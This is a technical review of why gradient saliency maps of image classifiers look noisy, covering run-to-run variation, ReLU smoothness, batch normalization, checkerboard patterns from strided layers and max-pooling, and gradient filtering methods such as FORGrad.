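Run-to-run variation is easier to measure in trained networks, because it only requires training the same network many times. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of each of three standard architectures and reported the average signal-to-noise ratio s for CIFAR-10 and for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One architecture, VGG-19, has 19 layers and no skip connections, and the other two are resnets. The last column gives the approximate cosine between the gradients of two separately trained copies, calculated as s²/(1 + s²).

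| Architecture | Ratio, CIFAR-10 | Ratio, Imagenette | Cosine between two copies, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.26 |
| VGG-19 | 0.436 | 0.585 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.435 | 0.444 | 0.16 |

Thirty unrelated maps would still give a ratio of about 1/√30, or 0.18, because the average of 30 random vectors is not exactly zero. The measured ratios are well above this, so the copies' maps are similar to some extent. The ratio also varied between classes, but it was not higher where predictions were better.

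Averaging the gradient maps of n networks multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √n. For ResNet-18, averaging 3 copies is enough to make the signal as large as the remaining noise, and averaging 26 makes it three times as large. ResNet-101 needs 6 and 46 copies to reach the same ratios.

The initial weights and the order of the training images both vary randomly between runs. To separate their effects, Woerl and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-18 from the same initial weights. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. This increase overstates the role of the initial weights, because fixing them also makes the average map longer by adding a component specific to those weights. If the variation from the two sources simply adds up, the two ratios imply that the initial weights account for only about an eighth of the total variance. Most of the variation that the paper's title attributes to initialization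 would then come from the training process. Woerl and colleagues say they use "initialization noise" as shorthand for both sources.

That estimate rests on a single comparison, and the ratios are not very stable. The ratio for varying starts is 0.694, higher than the 0.589 in the table, and Woerl and colleagues do not explain the difference. When they replaced their fast training schedule with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the ratio for ResNet-18 on Imagenette was 0.79, a third higher than the table's 0.589, though they call the two similar. Differences of 0.1 or less between architectures therefore mean little unless the rest of the set-up is identical.

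Their controlled comparison used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters per layer from 4 to 128, switched ReLU and max-pooling on and off, and trained 20 networks for each combination.

The ratio grew roughly with the square root of layer width, so using four times as many filters about doubled it. Woerl and colleagues attribute this to averaging over many paths through the network, whose random parts partly cancel. Adding layers consistently lowered the ratio. The largest drop came from adding a nonlinearity, and ReLU and max-pooling had similar effects.

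Woerl and colleagues also tested whether the sharp corner of ReLU causes the noise, but the test is weak. They replaced ReLU with softplus, its rounded version, in VGG-19 on Imagenette and reported no qualitative difference in the results. (One passage of the paper has "softmax" instead of "softplus", which must be an error because softmax acts on a whole list of scores at once.) Their table includes VGG-19 with ReLU only on CIFAR-10, so the Imagenette result has no direct comparison. They also don't give the value of β, which determines how rounded the corner is.

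Much of the variation seems to enter in the layers close to the pixels. GradCAM is an explanation method that combines a convolutional layer's activity with the gradient with respect to that layer's output. Applied to the last convolutional layer on Imagenette, it had a ratio of 2.363 for ResNet-18 and 3.171 for ResNet-101, so the deeper network had cleaner GradCAM maps even though its input gradients were noisier. The comparison is not exact, because GradCAM maps have a much lower resolution and depend on more than the gradient.

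Shattering could contribute to run-to-run variation. Small differences in the weights move the borders between linear regions, so the same image can lie in different regions in two trained copies. If rapid local changes were the main cause, averaging the gradient over nearby inputs should make the copies agree. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients, with mixed results. For ResNet-101, the ratio doubled on CIFAR-10, from 0.435 to 0.878, but rose only from 0.444 to 0.470 on Imagenette. They used just 50 images per dataset for the smoothed values, but on Imagenette, at least, most of the disagreement between copies seems to have another source.

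### Smoother activations and grainy maps

The corner of ReLU has a clearer effect on spatial noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured this noise with the expected frequency, which is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its share of the map's power. It is sensitive to small amounts of fine detail. A map with 90% of its power at frequency 1 and 10% at frequency 10 has an expected frequency of 1.9. If the split is 80% and 20%, the expected frequency is 2.8.

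Before computing the spectrum, they replace each pixel's gradient with its rank among all the pixels in the map. This prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the result and makes the measure depend on where the large and small values are, not on their magnitudes.

One group trained small feedforward convolutional networks with softplus in place of ReLU, at several values of β. They used softplus throughout training, which changed the classifier itself, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues swapped the activation function only when computing the map. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at two image sizes, with ten random starts per dataset, the expected frequency of the input gradients rose on average as β increased and softplus approached ReLU.

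On Imagenette, training with a smoother activation reduced spatial noise in the gradient more than applying SmoothGrad to a ReLU network did. Averaged over 1,000 images, the expected frequency of the raw gradient (multiplied by 10⁴) was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for the network with β = 0.9. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps, lowered the ReLU network's value only to 0.286.

To give all the networks in this comparison a similar amount of training, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped each one once its validation accuracy reached a cap. The cap on Imagenette was 60%, well below the 87% to 89% that the ResNet-18 copies of Woerl and colleagues reached on the same ten classes. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained for about 200 epochs without the cap, sharper activations still gave grainier maps, but the trend was less clear. The smoother networks also ended up less accurate, so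 some of the reduction in noise comes with worse classification.

Their theory explains the effect in two steps. The one that concerns the activation function starts from the neural tangent kernel of a very wide network. To calculate the kernel, one averages the product of a neuron's responses to two inputs over random weights, where the values entering the neuron are normal variables with variance σ² and correlation c. Smoothing ReLU with a bell curve of variance 1/β has the same effect as adding independent noise of that variance to both values, which lowers their correlation to

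c σ² / (σ² + 1/β).

The proof uses β for the added variance, but by its own definition of β, the variance should be 1/β. With σ² = 1 and β = 1, the formula gives even two identical inputs a correlation of only ½, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

Smoothing the ReLU removes the sharp behaviour at small angles. With ordinary ReLU, the correlation between the gradients at two nearby inputs falls in proportion to the angle between the inputs, whereas with the smoothed function it falls in proportion to the square of the angle. For two inputs 0.01 radians apart, one ReLU layer lowers the correlation by about 0.3%, and one smoothed layer with β = 1 lowers it by about 0.001%. A smoother activation should therefore make the gradient change less between nearby inputs, at least in very wide random networks.

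The other step is the theorem that links the sharpness of the network's function to the graininess of its maps. It describes a trained network as a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training images,

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where the kernel k measures similarity. The kernel of a ReLU network resembles the Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide, and the gradient of the score consists of derivatives of k.

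The proof compares one row of pixels in the explained image with the same row in one training image. Where the explained image changes from darker to brighter than the training image, their difference passes through zero and the derivative of the Laplace kernel jumps from positive to negative. This jump puts a sharp edge, which contains strong high frequencies, into the saliency map. A Gaussian kernel has a rounded peak, so its derivative passes smoothly through zero and leaves no edge. The proof needs only one crossing, because further crossings only multiply the result by a constant. It also assumes that neighbouring pixels are similar, because otherwise irregularities in the images would hide the difference between the kernels.

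The argument's weak point is that it applies the kernel to one pixel at a time, although the kernel it starts from depends on the distance between whole images. With such a kernel, each training image contributes a term proportional to its difference from the input image, and this term crosses zero without a jump whether the kernel's peak is sharp or rounded. Kernels built for convolutional networks, which compare small patches, might come closer to the pixel-by-pixel version, but Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the general one. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for a link between sharp activation functions and grainy maps, although a ReLU vision transformer had slightly smoother maps than one with a rounded activation.

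### Depth and skip connections

The results for other design choices look contradictory if different kinds of noise are treated as one. The entries below for random networks come from the theory and experiments in the previous sections.

| Change to the network | Gradients at different inputs | Spatial noise | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | less alike (random networks) | little effect | more |
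| Wider layers | no comparison in trained networks | no comparison | less |
| Smoother ReLU | more alike (theory) | less | little change, in one weak test |
| Skip connections | more alike (random networks) | slightly more | no controlled comparison |
| Batch normalization | less alike without skip connections, more alike with them (random networks) | more | no comparison with an unnormalized network |

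In random networks, depth reduces the correlation between gradients at different inputs, and in the experiments of Woerl and colleagues it made the gradients of separately trained copies differ more. But when Mehrpanah and colleagues varied the depth of their Imagenette networks, the spatial spectrum of the gradient maps hardly changed. This agrees with the kernel theory, in which depth changes the fine detail of a ReLU network's function only by a constant factor. The networks were shallow, though, with five layers in the standard Imagenette set-up, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect at 50 or 100 layers.

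Mehrpanah and colleagues tested skip connections and batch normalization in somewhat deeper networks trained on Imagenette, and they report the results only as plots. Skip connections slightly increased the high-frequency part of the gradient maps, and batch normalization generally increased it by a large amount. A rounded activation function with β = 1 lowered the expected frequency in every combination. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made a negligible difference, so noisy training data do not seem to smooth the maps as smoother activations do.

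Mehrpanah and colleagues note that their result for skip connections seems to conflict with Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that skip connections reduce gradient noise, and they leave the conflict for future work. The two findings are compatible because Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs in untrained networks, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how grainy individual maps are after training.

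The part of the gradient that travels along the skip connections is the same for every input, but it can still vary irregularly from pixel to pixel, like the weights of the linear classifier whose gradient map looks like static. Skip connections can even help fine detail reach the output, because they carry the early layers' responses past the later layers.

These experiments do not show how skip connections affect run-to-run variation. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 had a higher ratio than VGG-19, which lacks skip connections. On Imagenette their ratios were equal, but VGG-19 used softplus there. The architectures also differ in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of skip connections.

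Comparing the expected frequencies of different networks also doesn't show the effect of skip connections and batch normalization, because Mehrpanah and colleagues consider the values comparable only within the same architecture and dataset. They report 0.263 for the raw gradients of a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, lower than the 0.390 for their plain ReLU network on Imagenette, even though ResNet-50 contains both components.

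### Batch normalization

Batch normalization has the strongest reported effect of any component on how a gradient map looks. It probably has this effect because it multiplies the gradient through each filter by about γ/σ, the learned scale divided by the standard deviation of the filter's output. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so filters that detect fine detail tend to have weak outputs. If the standard deviation is 0.01 for a fine-detail filter and 1 for a broad-shape filter, normalization with equal γ amplifies the gradient through the fine-detail filter 100 times as much. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but they note that their result agrees with work by Cai and colleagues (2024) on how normalization helps networks learn high frequencies.

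Measurements between nearby inputs support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In the MNIST networks of Zhang and Wu, batch normalization split the input space into more and smaller linear regions. To estimate a region's size, they found the point in it where the network was most confident of each of the ten classes, then measured the distance from a test image to the farthest of these points. Batch normalization reduced this distance from 26.35 to 14.90 at the higher of two learning rates and from 23.81 to 7.61 at the lower one. It also made the gradients of neighbouring regions slightly less similar.

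The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) summarizes these findings as more gradient variability across adjacent regions, but it does not mention that similarity fell only slightly. Smaller regions still matter for saliency maps because the same change to an image crosses more borders, and the gradient can change at each one.

Zhang and Wu also found that batch normalization made the gradients of different hidden neurons, all taken at one image, closer to perpendicular. They warn against calling this shattering, because a network could have very diverse neurons and still combine them into a gradient that barely changes between images.

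Batch normalization also seems to make classifiers less robust. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, report that it reduced robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets. When they replaced batch normalization with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, vulnerability no longer depended on the number of input values. They consider their results consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that batch normalization makes gradients explode in very deep networks.

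Vulnerability to attack is only indirect evidence of noisy gradients. An attack succeeds if it changes the score enough within the permitted range, and a large gradient is sufficient for that. A linear classifier with large weights, for example, is easy to attack even though its gradient is the same for every input. The results of Galloway and colleagues therefore fit the idea that normalized networks rely more on fine detail, but they don't establish it.

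*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) instead attributes the vulnerability to the fixed mean and variance that batch normalization uses after training. These are running averages from the training images, so they suit new images only if those images come from the same distribution. An adversarial perturbation shifts the distribution of values inside the network, so the stored mean and variance no longer fit.

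This mismatch arises only for adversarially perturbed images. The maps in which Mehrpanah and colleagues found more high-frequency detail did not involve such perturbations, so the mismatch cannot explain their result. The amplification of weak filters could, because the factor γ/σ applies to every image.

Only Woerl and colleagues have compared normalization methods for run-to-run variation. They trained one set of ResNet-18 networks with batch normalization and another with instance normalization, which computes each channel's mean and variance from a single image instead of a batch. The ratios were 0.694 and 0.702, a difference far smaller than the unexplained gap between their two values for ResNet-18 on Imagenette. Both methods divide by a standard deviation, so both can amplify weak filters. Testing the effect of this amplification would require a third set of networks, trained without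 normalization to the same accuracy.

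## Checkerboard patterns from strides and max-pooling

Some spatial noise comes from the layers that shrink the image, and it can appear even where the gradient is identical at every input. A convolutional classifier typically reduces a 224 × 224 pixel photograph to a 7 × 7 grid in five steps, each of which halves the height and width. At each step, the backward pass spreads the gradient back over the larger grid, often unevenly.

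### The backward pass through a strided convolution

The stride of a convolution is the number of positions the filter moves between one output and the next. With a 2 × 2 filter and stride 2, the windows tile the image without overlapping. Take the filter with weights 1 and 1 in its upper row and 1 and −1 in its lower row, and apply it to a 4 × 4 image of ones. Each of the four windows gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the sum of the outputs is 8. Every pixel lies in exactly one window and meets exactly one weight, which is therefore its derivative:

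```
 1   1   1   1
 1  −1   1  −1
 1   1   1   1
 1  −1   1  −1
```

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) uses this filter on a larger image to explain checkerboard noise. The layer is linear, so the grid would be the same for any image, and there is no shattering. With stride 1, every pixel away from the edge would lie in four windows and be multiplied by each of the four weights, so its derivative would be 2 and the pattern would disappear.

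Counting rows i and columns j from zero, the grid equals

½ [1 + (−1)^i + (−1)^j − (−1)^(i+j)].

The first term is constant across the image. The other three carry three quarters of the power and alternate from pixel to pixel, which is the highest frequency an image can contain.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, describe a second cause of the pattern. In the backward pass, each output position distributes its gradient over the window it came from, and these windows overlap unevenly if the filter size is not divisible by the stride. A 3 × 3 filter with stride 2 and all weights equal to 1 gives this gradient away from the edges:

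```
1  2  1  2
2  4  2  4
1  2  1  2
2  4  2  4
```

Some pixels get four times the gradient of others even though all the weights are equal. A 2 × 2 filter avoids the uneven overlap but can still produce a checkerboard if its weights are unequal, as in the first example. Odena and colleagues mostly study image generators, which run the same operation forwards. They found that generators with even overlap still often learn weights that produce a checkerboard.

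They also tested the effect of the backward pass directly. In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns from the gradient of a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. When the discriminator's first layer had stride 2, the generated images showed strong patterns that repeated every two pixels. When that layer was an ordinary convolution instead, the patterns were very mild.

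Strided layers further from the input leave coarser patterns. After three halvings, neighbouring grid positions are 8 pixels apart in the image, so a pattern that alternates between them repeats every 16 pixels. Five halvings can therefore leave patterns with periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. Ordinary convolutions between the strided layers weaken these patterns. A 2 × 2 convolution with four equal weights would completely cancel a pattern that repeats every two grid positions, but learned filters rarely have equal weights, so they usually leave part of it.

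### Layers that drop positions

A 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2 is the extreme case. It multiplies every second value in every second row by a weight w and skips the rest, so the gradient of the sum of its outputs on the 4 × 4 image is

```
w  0  w  0
0  0  0  0
w  0  w  0
0  0  0  0
```

Three quarters of the pixels receive no gradient, because changing them does not change the output. Three quarters of the gradient's power is again in patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel.

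Max-pooling with a 2 × 2 window and stride 2 also passes the gradient to one pixel in four, but the image determines which one. On an image of ones, all four values in a window tie and the gradient is not defined, so the example needs unequal values. For the image on the left, the gradient of the summed outputs is on the right:

```
3  1  2  5        1  0  0  1
0  2  4  1        0  0  0  0
1  6  0  2        0  1  0  0
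2  3  7  1        0  0  1  0
```

Three quarters of the power is again outside the constant part, but it is spread over many frequencies, so the result looks more like static than a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues saw both kinds of pattern in images optimized with a network's gradients and suspected that max-pooling caused the less regular one.

Average-pooling over a 2 × 2 window gives every pixel the same derivative, ¼, so a uniform gradient stays uniform in the backward pass. When neighbouring windows receive different gradients, the gradient map consists of flat 2 × 2 blocks. The steps between blocks still contain some high frequencies, but far fewer than isolated spikes do.

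### Downsampling on the skip path

Resnets contain layers of this extreme kind. Whenever the main path shrinks the grid, the skip path must shrink it too so that the two can be added. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that their ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain 1 × 1 convolutions with stride 2, which pass gradient back to only a quarter of their input positions. Whether the other positions receive any gradient depends on the main path, which differs between common versions of the architecture.

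In the following comparison, the first two rows come from the source code of the software library Keras, and the third describes torchvision, PyTorch's image-model library.

| Version | Skip path | Main path | Positions without gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras ResNet50 | 1 × 1 convolution, stride 2 | begins with a 1 × 1 convolution, stride 2 | three quarters |
| Keras ResNet50V2 | max-pooling with a 1 × 1 window, stride 2 | 3 × 3 convolution, stride 2 | none |
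| torchvision ResNet50 | 1 × 1 convolution, stride 2 | 3 × 3 convolution, stride 2 | none |

In the first version, both paths pick the same quarter of the positions, so the block ignores the other three quarters of the values that the previous block computed. The gradient for those ignored values is exactly zero. In the V2 version, the skip path uses a max-pooling layer, but its window contains a single value, so the layer only drops positions. The same layer appears in Debian's *resnet common*, an older copy of the same code, and in the V2 network in Objax, another library.

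A 3 × 3 convolution with stride 2 on the main path fills the gaps, because its windows together cover every position. How well it fills them depends on the size of its contribution. Suppose that every output position has gradient 1, that the skip path passes it on unchanged, and that every weight of the main path's filter is 0.1. In the alignment that the V2 code uses, the positions on the skip path's grid lie in one window each and their neighbours lie in two or four, so the combined gradient is

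```
1.1  0.2  1.1  0.2
0.2  0.4  0.2  0.4
1.1  0.2  1.1  0.2
0.2  0.4  0.2  0.4
```

No position is empty, but the grid is still clearly visible. This is only a rough picture, because real branches have many channels with weights of both signs. But batch normalization makes the branches of a random resnet contribute little, which should leave the grid more visible than equal contributions would.

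The grid can also persist through many layers. Every earlier block in the same stage (the run of blocks between two halvings of resolution) has an identity skip connection that passes the pattern back unchanged, and only the branches blur it. In a network without skip connections, the entire gradient passes through the convolutions.

### Frequency slopes in ResNet50 and VGG16

Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient from the prediction back towards the pixels and fitted a line to its spatial power spectrum at each layer. A slope closer to zero means the gradient has more fine detail.

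In a trained ResNet50V2, the gradient in the last stage had no strong high-frequency pattern. A checkerboard appeared after the first halving of resolution. The slope jumped at each halving, then stayed roughly constant within the stage. In a trained VGG16, which has no skip connections, the slope jumped at the max-pooling layers, then fell within each stage because the convolutions smoothed the gradient. Skip connections could explain the difference by carrying the checkerboard past the convolutions, but Muzellec and colleagues did not test this.

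The jumps themselves are weaker evidence than they look. Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes in different stages are not comparable, because the grids differ in size and the spectra therefore differ in length, and a jump between stages is such a comparison. Comparing different networks at the same layer avoids the problem, and they made two comparisons of this kind:

- An untrained ResNet50 showed nearly the same slopes as the trained one, and an untrained VGG16 had slightly more high-frequency power than the trained one. The pattern therefore comes largely from the architecture.
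- Networks with average-pooling had less high-frequency power. In VGG16, max-pooling left spectra that rose towards the highest frequencies, whereas average-pooling left less fine detail than the convolutions did.

Muzellec and colleagues name max-pooling as the main source of the patterns. The evidence supports this for VGG16, which shrinks the image only by max-pooling, but the conclusion is too specific for the resnet. They probably used the Keras version of ResNet50V2, where the pooling layers between stages are 1 × 1 and sit on the skip path. The only max-pooling over several values has a 3 × 3 window and comes right after the first convolution. Replacing the maximum of a single value by its average changes nothing, so the average-pooling network must have used larger windows, or else its smoother gradients came from other changes. That network also replaced the strided convolutions.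 The resnet experiment is therefore evidence that downsampling in general causes the patterns, but it can't separate the effect of dropped positions on the skip path from that of uneven overlap on the main path.

They also varied the stride of max-pooling in VGG16. Stride 1, which does not shrink the image, introduced less high-frequency content than stride 2, and going from 2 to 4 made little further difference. Stride 1 removes the fixed spacing between windows but does not make max-pooling smooth, because each maximum still selects a single pixel. In the 4 × 4 example above, nine overlapping windows would pass gradient to only five of the 16 pixels, with values between 1 and 3.

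### Filtering the gradient

If downsampling adds high frequencies to the gradient, one can remove them afterwards. FORGrad, the method of Muzellec and colleagues, computes the Fourier transform of the gradient, deletes everything above a cut-off frequency and transforms the result back. For each network and explanation method, they choose the cut-off that gives the highest average faithfulness on 1,280 ImageNet images, then evaluate it on 1,280 others.

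Faithfulness here is the difference between two scores. For the insertion score, pixels appear on an empty image in order of importance, and a good map makes the class probability rise early. For the deletion score, the most important pixels disappear first, and a good map makes the probability fall early, so a low score is better. Faithfulness is insertion minus deletion. These are the values for ResNet50:

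| Method | Unfiltered | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |

VarGrad and SquareGrad, which take the variance and the mean square of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, gained nothing from filtering. For comparison, RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the prediction, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, against less than one second for the filtered gradient. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, filtering raised the plain gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 but lowered that of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07. On a vision transformer, the plain gradient gained only 0.01. Filtering helped most of these methods on ResNet50, but the claim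 that it consistently improves them is too strong.

Part of the gain depends on how the test removes pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of a constant, filtering raised SmoothGrad's faithfulness only from 0.18 to 0.21. The plain gradient still improved from 0.17 to 0.28, but only because its insertion score rose from 0.27 to 0.37. Its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. A filtered map inserts connected patches of the object, which a network can probably recognize more easily than the same number of scattered pixels. Smoothness alone is not enough, since random smooth blobs scored −0.018 in a control experiment, slightly below the 0.041 of randomly scattered pixels.

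Another measure, μFidelity, hides random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the prediction with the importance the map assigned to them. Filtering barely changed the plain gradient's score (0.40 before and 0.39 after). Muzellec and colleagues consider μFidelity biased towards fine detail, because randomly scattered pixels scored 0.31 and random blobs only 0.14.

The optimal cut-off was also often very low. In one example it was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering. A much milder filter would be enough to remove a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. A filter this strong also removes coarser patterns from deeper layers, irregular noise from other sources and any real fine detail, so the improvement doesn't show which of these mattered.

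### The Taylor test

Muzellec and colleagues offer a separate argument that the removed frequencies carry little information. It uses the linear approximation of the output near an image, where ε is a small change:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x).

They replaced the gradient with filtered versions and measured how much the prediction error grew. Even strongly filtered gradients gave errors close to that of the full gradient. Shuffling the gradient's pixels, or replacing the gradient with random noise or zeros, gave much larger errors.

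The test's findings depend on the perturbation ε. Suppose a strided layer takes the first and third pixels from a row of four, so that f = x₁ + x₃ and the gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0). A low-pass filter that removes the alternation turns this gradient into (½, ½, ½, ½). If every pixel gets brighter by 0.1, the output rises by 0.2, and both gradients predict this exactly. If the pixels change by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, the output also rises by 0.2, but the filtered gradient predicts no change. A filtered gradient therefore approximates the effect of smooth image changes well, but does so poorly when the changes contain the removed frequencies.

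The reference error also matters, because a deep network's gradient can change over tiny distances, so even the full gradient may predict the output badly. If its prediction is off by 1.0, leaving out detail that accounts for a change of 0.05 hardly affects the comparison. The controls show that the whole gradient has some predictive value at these distances, but a direct test of fine detail would use input changes containing only high frequencies.

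### Replacing the layer

Herdt and colleagues try to remove the noise where it arises. They compute gradient maps at hidden layers and enlarge them to the size of the image. In their ResNet34 examples, the hidden-layer maps had a strong checkerboard pattern, but the input map did not. The pattern can therefore fade as the gradient propagates back to the input, and the remaining noise in an input map may come mainly from other sources.

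They compare three replacements for the strided convolutions, except the first one in the network:

- The bilinear surrogate consists of two ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions with bilinear downsampling between them, which averages neighbouring values. Ten epochs of training teach each surrogate to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
- The backward hook leaves the forward pass alone. It shifts the gradient that the layer returns by zero or one position in each direction and averages the four results.
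- The forward hook makes the same four shifts on the layer's input and averages the outputs, so its ordinary backward pass is smooth.

For the 2 × 2 filter at the start of this section, the backward hook averages 1, 1, 1 and −1 to give ½ at every pixel. For the 1 × 1 convolution, it gives w/4 at every pixel, which is w times the gradient of average-pooling.

| | Bilinear surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
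|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 accuracy on ImageNet (original 73.29%) | 73.12% | unchanged | 53.25% |
| ResNet50 accuracy on ImageNet (original 76.15%) | 76.05% | unchanged | 73.00% |
| Total variation of the gradient map | −12.6% | −19.5% | −21.8% |
| Insertion score with DeepLIFT | +2.14% | +0.84% | −7.02% |
| Deletion score with DeepLIFT (lower is better) | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values in the rescaled map, so it is higher for grainier maps, as is the expected frequency. The total variation figures are averages over four classifiers, including one trained on tissue scans, while the insertion and deletion changes are for the three ImageNet networks. All three methods made hidden-layer maps smoother, but they left roughly 80% or more of the total variation.

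The deletion scores got worse with every method. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on some positions more than others because of its strided convolutions. The surrogate spreads its reliance more evenly, so deleting the same number of pixels does less damage. If so, the checkerboard partly reflected the original network's uneven reliance on its input.

The three replacements also differ in what their maps mean. A gradient gives the change in the output for a small enough change in the input, but the backward hook's map does not. At the pixels where the 2 × 2 filter has weight −1, the hook gives +½, which implies that brightening such a pixel raises the sum of the outputs, when it actually lowers it. At the positions that a 1 × 1 convolution skips, the hook gives w/4, although these positions don't affect the layer's output. In a deep network, the hook's map is also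 not the gradient of the forward-hook network, because the two networks have different active neurons. The map is best read as a local average over positions, and it can't show which individual position matters.

The surrogate's map is a true gradient of the surrogate, not of the original network. Similar outputs do not guarantee similar gradients, and here the gradients differ by design. The map explains the predictions correctly if the surrogate replaces the original in use; otherwise it explains only a close imitation of the network in use. FORGrad's map acts as a true gradient only for image changes that contain none of the frequencies it removes.

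Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, adds learned corrections to the backward signal alone. At the boundaries between stages and at the input, each correction subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Shu trains the corrections to reconstruct the input image from the backward signals while keeping the classifier fixed. On ImageNet, the reconstructions from a ResNet-50 reached a structural similarity of 0.417 with the original images, compared with 0.048 for the uncorrected backward pass.

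These images are clearer, but each backward pass starts from the activity of one hidden channel rather than a class score, and training rewards resemblance to the photograph. The corrections also don't erase a checkerboard directly. Shu proves that each correction rescales all spatial differences within a channel by the same factor, so a checkerboard in one channel can fade only when later steps combine it with other channels.

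*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) proposes a convolution with fixed smoothing weights to prevent checkerboard patterns in both the forward and the backward pass. A classifier with such layers needs no correction to its backward pass, so its map can be smooth and still be the true gradient of the network that makes the predictions.

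## Whether the noise describes the model or is an artefact

Backpropagation computes the gradient correctly, apart from rounding, so the dispute over noisy saliency maps is about what the derivatives mean. People usually use these maps to learn which pixels the network relies on to tell classes apart in real photographs. A map can correctly show how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel without answering that question.

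### Competing explanations

Kim and colleagues collected the explanations that others had offered for noisy maps and added one of their own:

- The map is truthful. Pixels that look randomly scattered to a person really are important for the network's decision.
- The gradient fluctuates. ReLU and max-pooling make it jump between nearby inputs, so much of the map is local variation that means nothing for the decision.
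- The network never learned to discard irrelevant features. If a background feature gives a ReLU a positive input, it passes through, and the gradient flows back to the background pixels.

The ideas that the noisy map is truthful and that the gradient fluctuates are attributed to Smilkov and colleagues. Another proposed explanation is saturation, where the score flattens out near the image. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so its derivative at x = 2 is zero even though x produced the whole score. Saturation can explain why an important pixel is dark in the map, but it doesn't explain the noise.

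The explanations imply different results. Training the noise away should reduce accuracy if the network uses the scattered pixels, but not if it only discards irrelevant features. If jumps in the gradient cause the noise, maps should get cleaner as the gradient gets more stable near the image. Jumps cannot fully explain spatial noise, because even a linear classifier can have a map that looks like static.

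### A patch that never changes

To test whether saliency maps accurately describe the model, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left 10 × 10 pixels of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same patch of random values and trained a small network with four convolutional layers. It reached a test accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for the same network trained on the original images. The patch cannot help to tell the classes apart because it is identical in every image, but the saliency maps were clearly nonzero there. They were also nonzero in the patch's inner 8 × 8 pixels, which the team checked to exclude the effect of filters that cover both the patch and the ordinary pixels around it.

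Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, though they add that some noise may not come from irrelevant features. Their conclusion is too strong, because training does not push the network to become insensitive to a constant patch.

A linear model shows why. Suppose the patch has two pixels, both equal to 0.5 in every image, and their initial weights are 0.3 and −0.1. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so both weights always move by the same amount. Training might change them to 0.4 and 0, but their difference stays 0.4. The patch adds the same number to the score of every image, and the bias can compensate for it. Changing the patch to (0.6, 0.4), which never happens in the data, would raise the score by 0.04, as the gradient (0.4, 0) predicts.

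Another reason a convolutional network responds to the patch is that it applies the same filters at every position, so filters that learned to detect the edges of cars and horses also respond to random pixels in a corner. In Kim and colleagues' network, only the layers after the convolutions have separate weights for each position.

A better test would have used a fresh random patch in every image. Any sensitivity to the patch would then add random variation to the scores, so training would tend to remove that sensitivity. Changing the patch after training and recording the scores would also show directly whether the gradient at the patch is correct.

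The experiment is therefore good evidence that bright pixels in a map need not help the network classify. It supports the idea that networks keep irrelevant features, and it is consistent with the map correctly describing the network's sensitivity. It covers only single maps, but the same mechanism could add to variation between training runs, because the part of the weights that training never changes differs between random initializations.

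### Background and object features

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the network discards the background. They outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, and blanked out intermediate-layer features in random order, either on the object or on the background. After each step they recorded the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, averaged over 50 random orders. Blanking out object features reduced this margin more than blanking out background features. Yet when they looked at the layers' activity, the network seemed to retain both kinds of feature about equally often.

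That combination fits their explanation, but they compared how often features survive only by eye and left a count for later work. The occlusion test also shows only that the background matters less than the object, not that it is irrelevant. A sky behind an aeroplane may well help a CIFAR-10 classifier, and a nonzero gradient there would then be correct.

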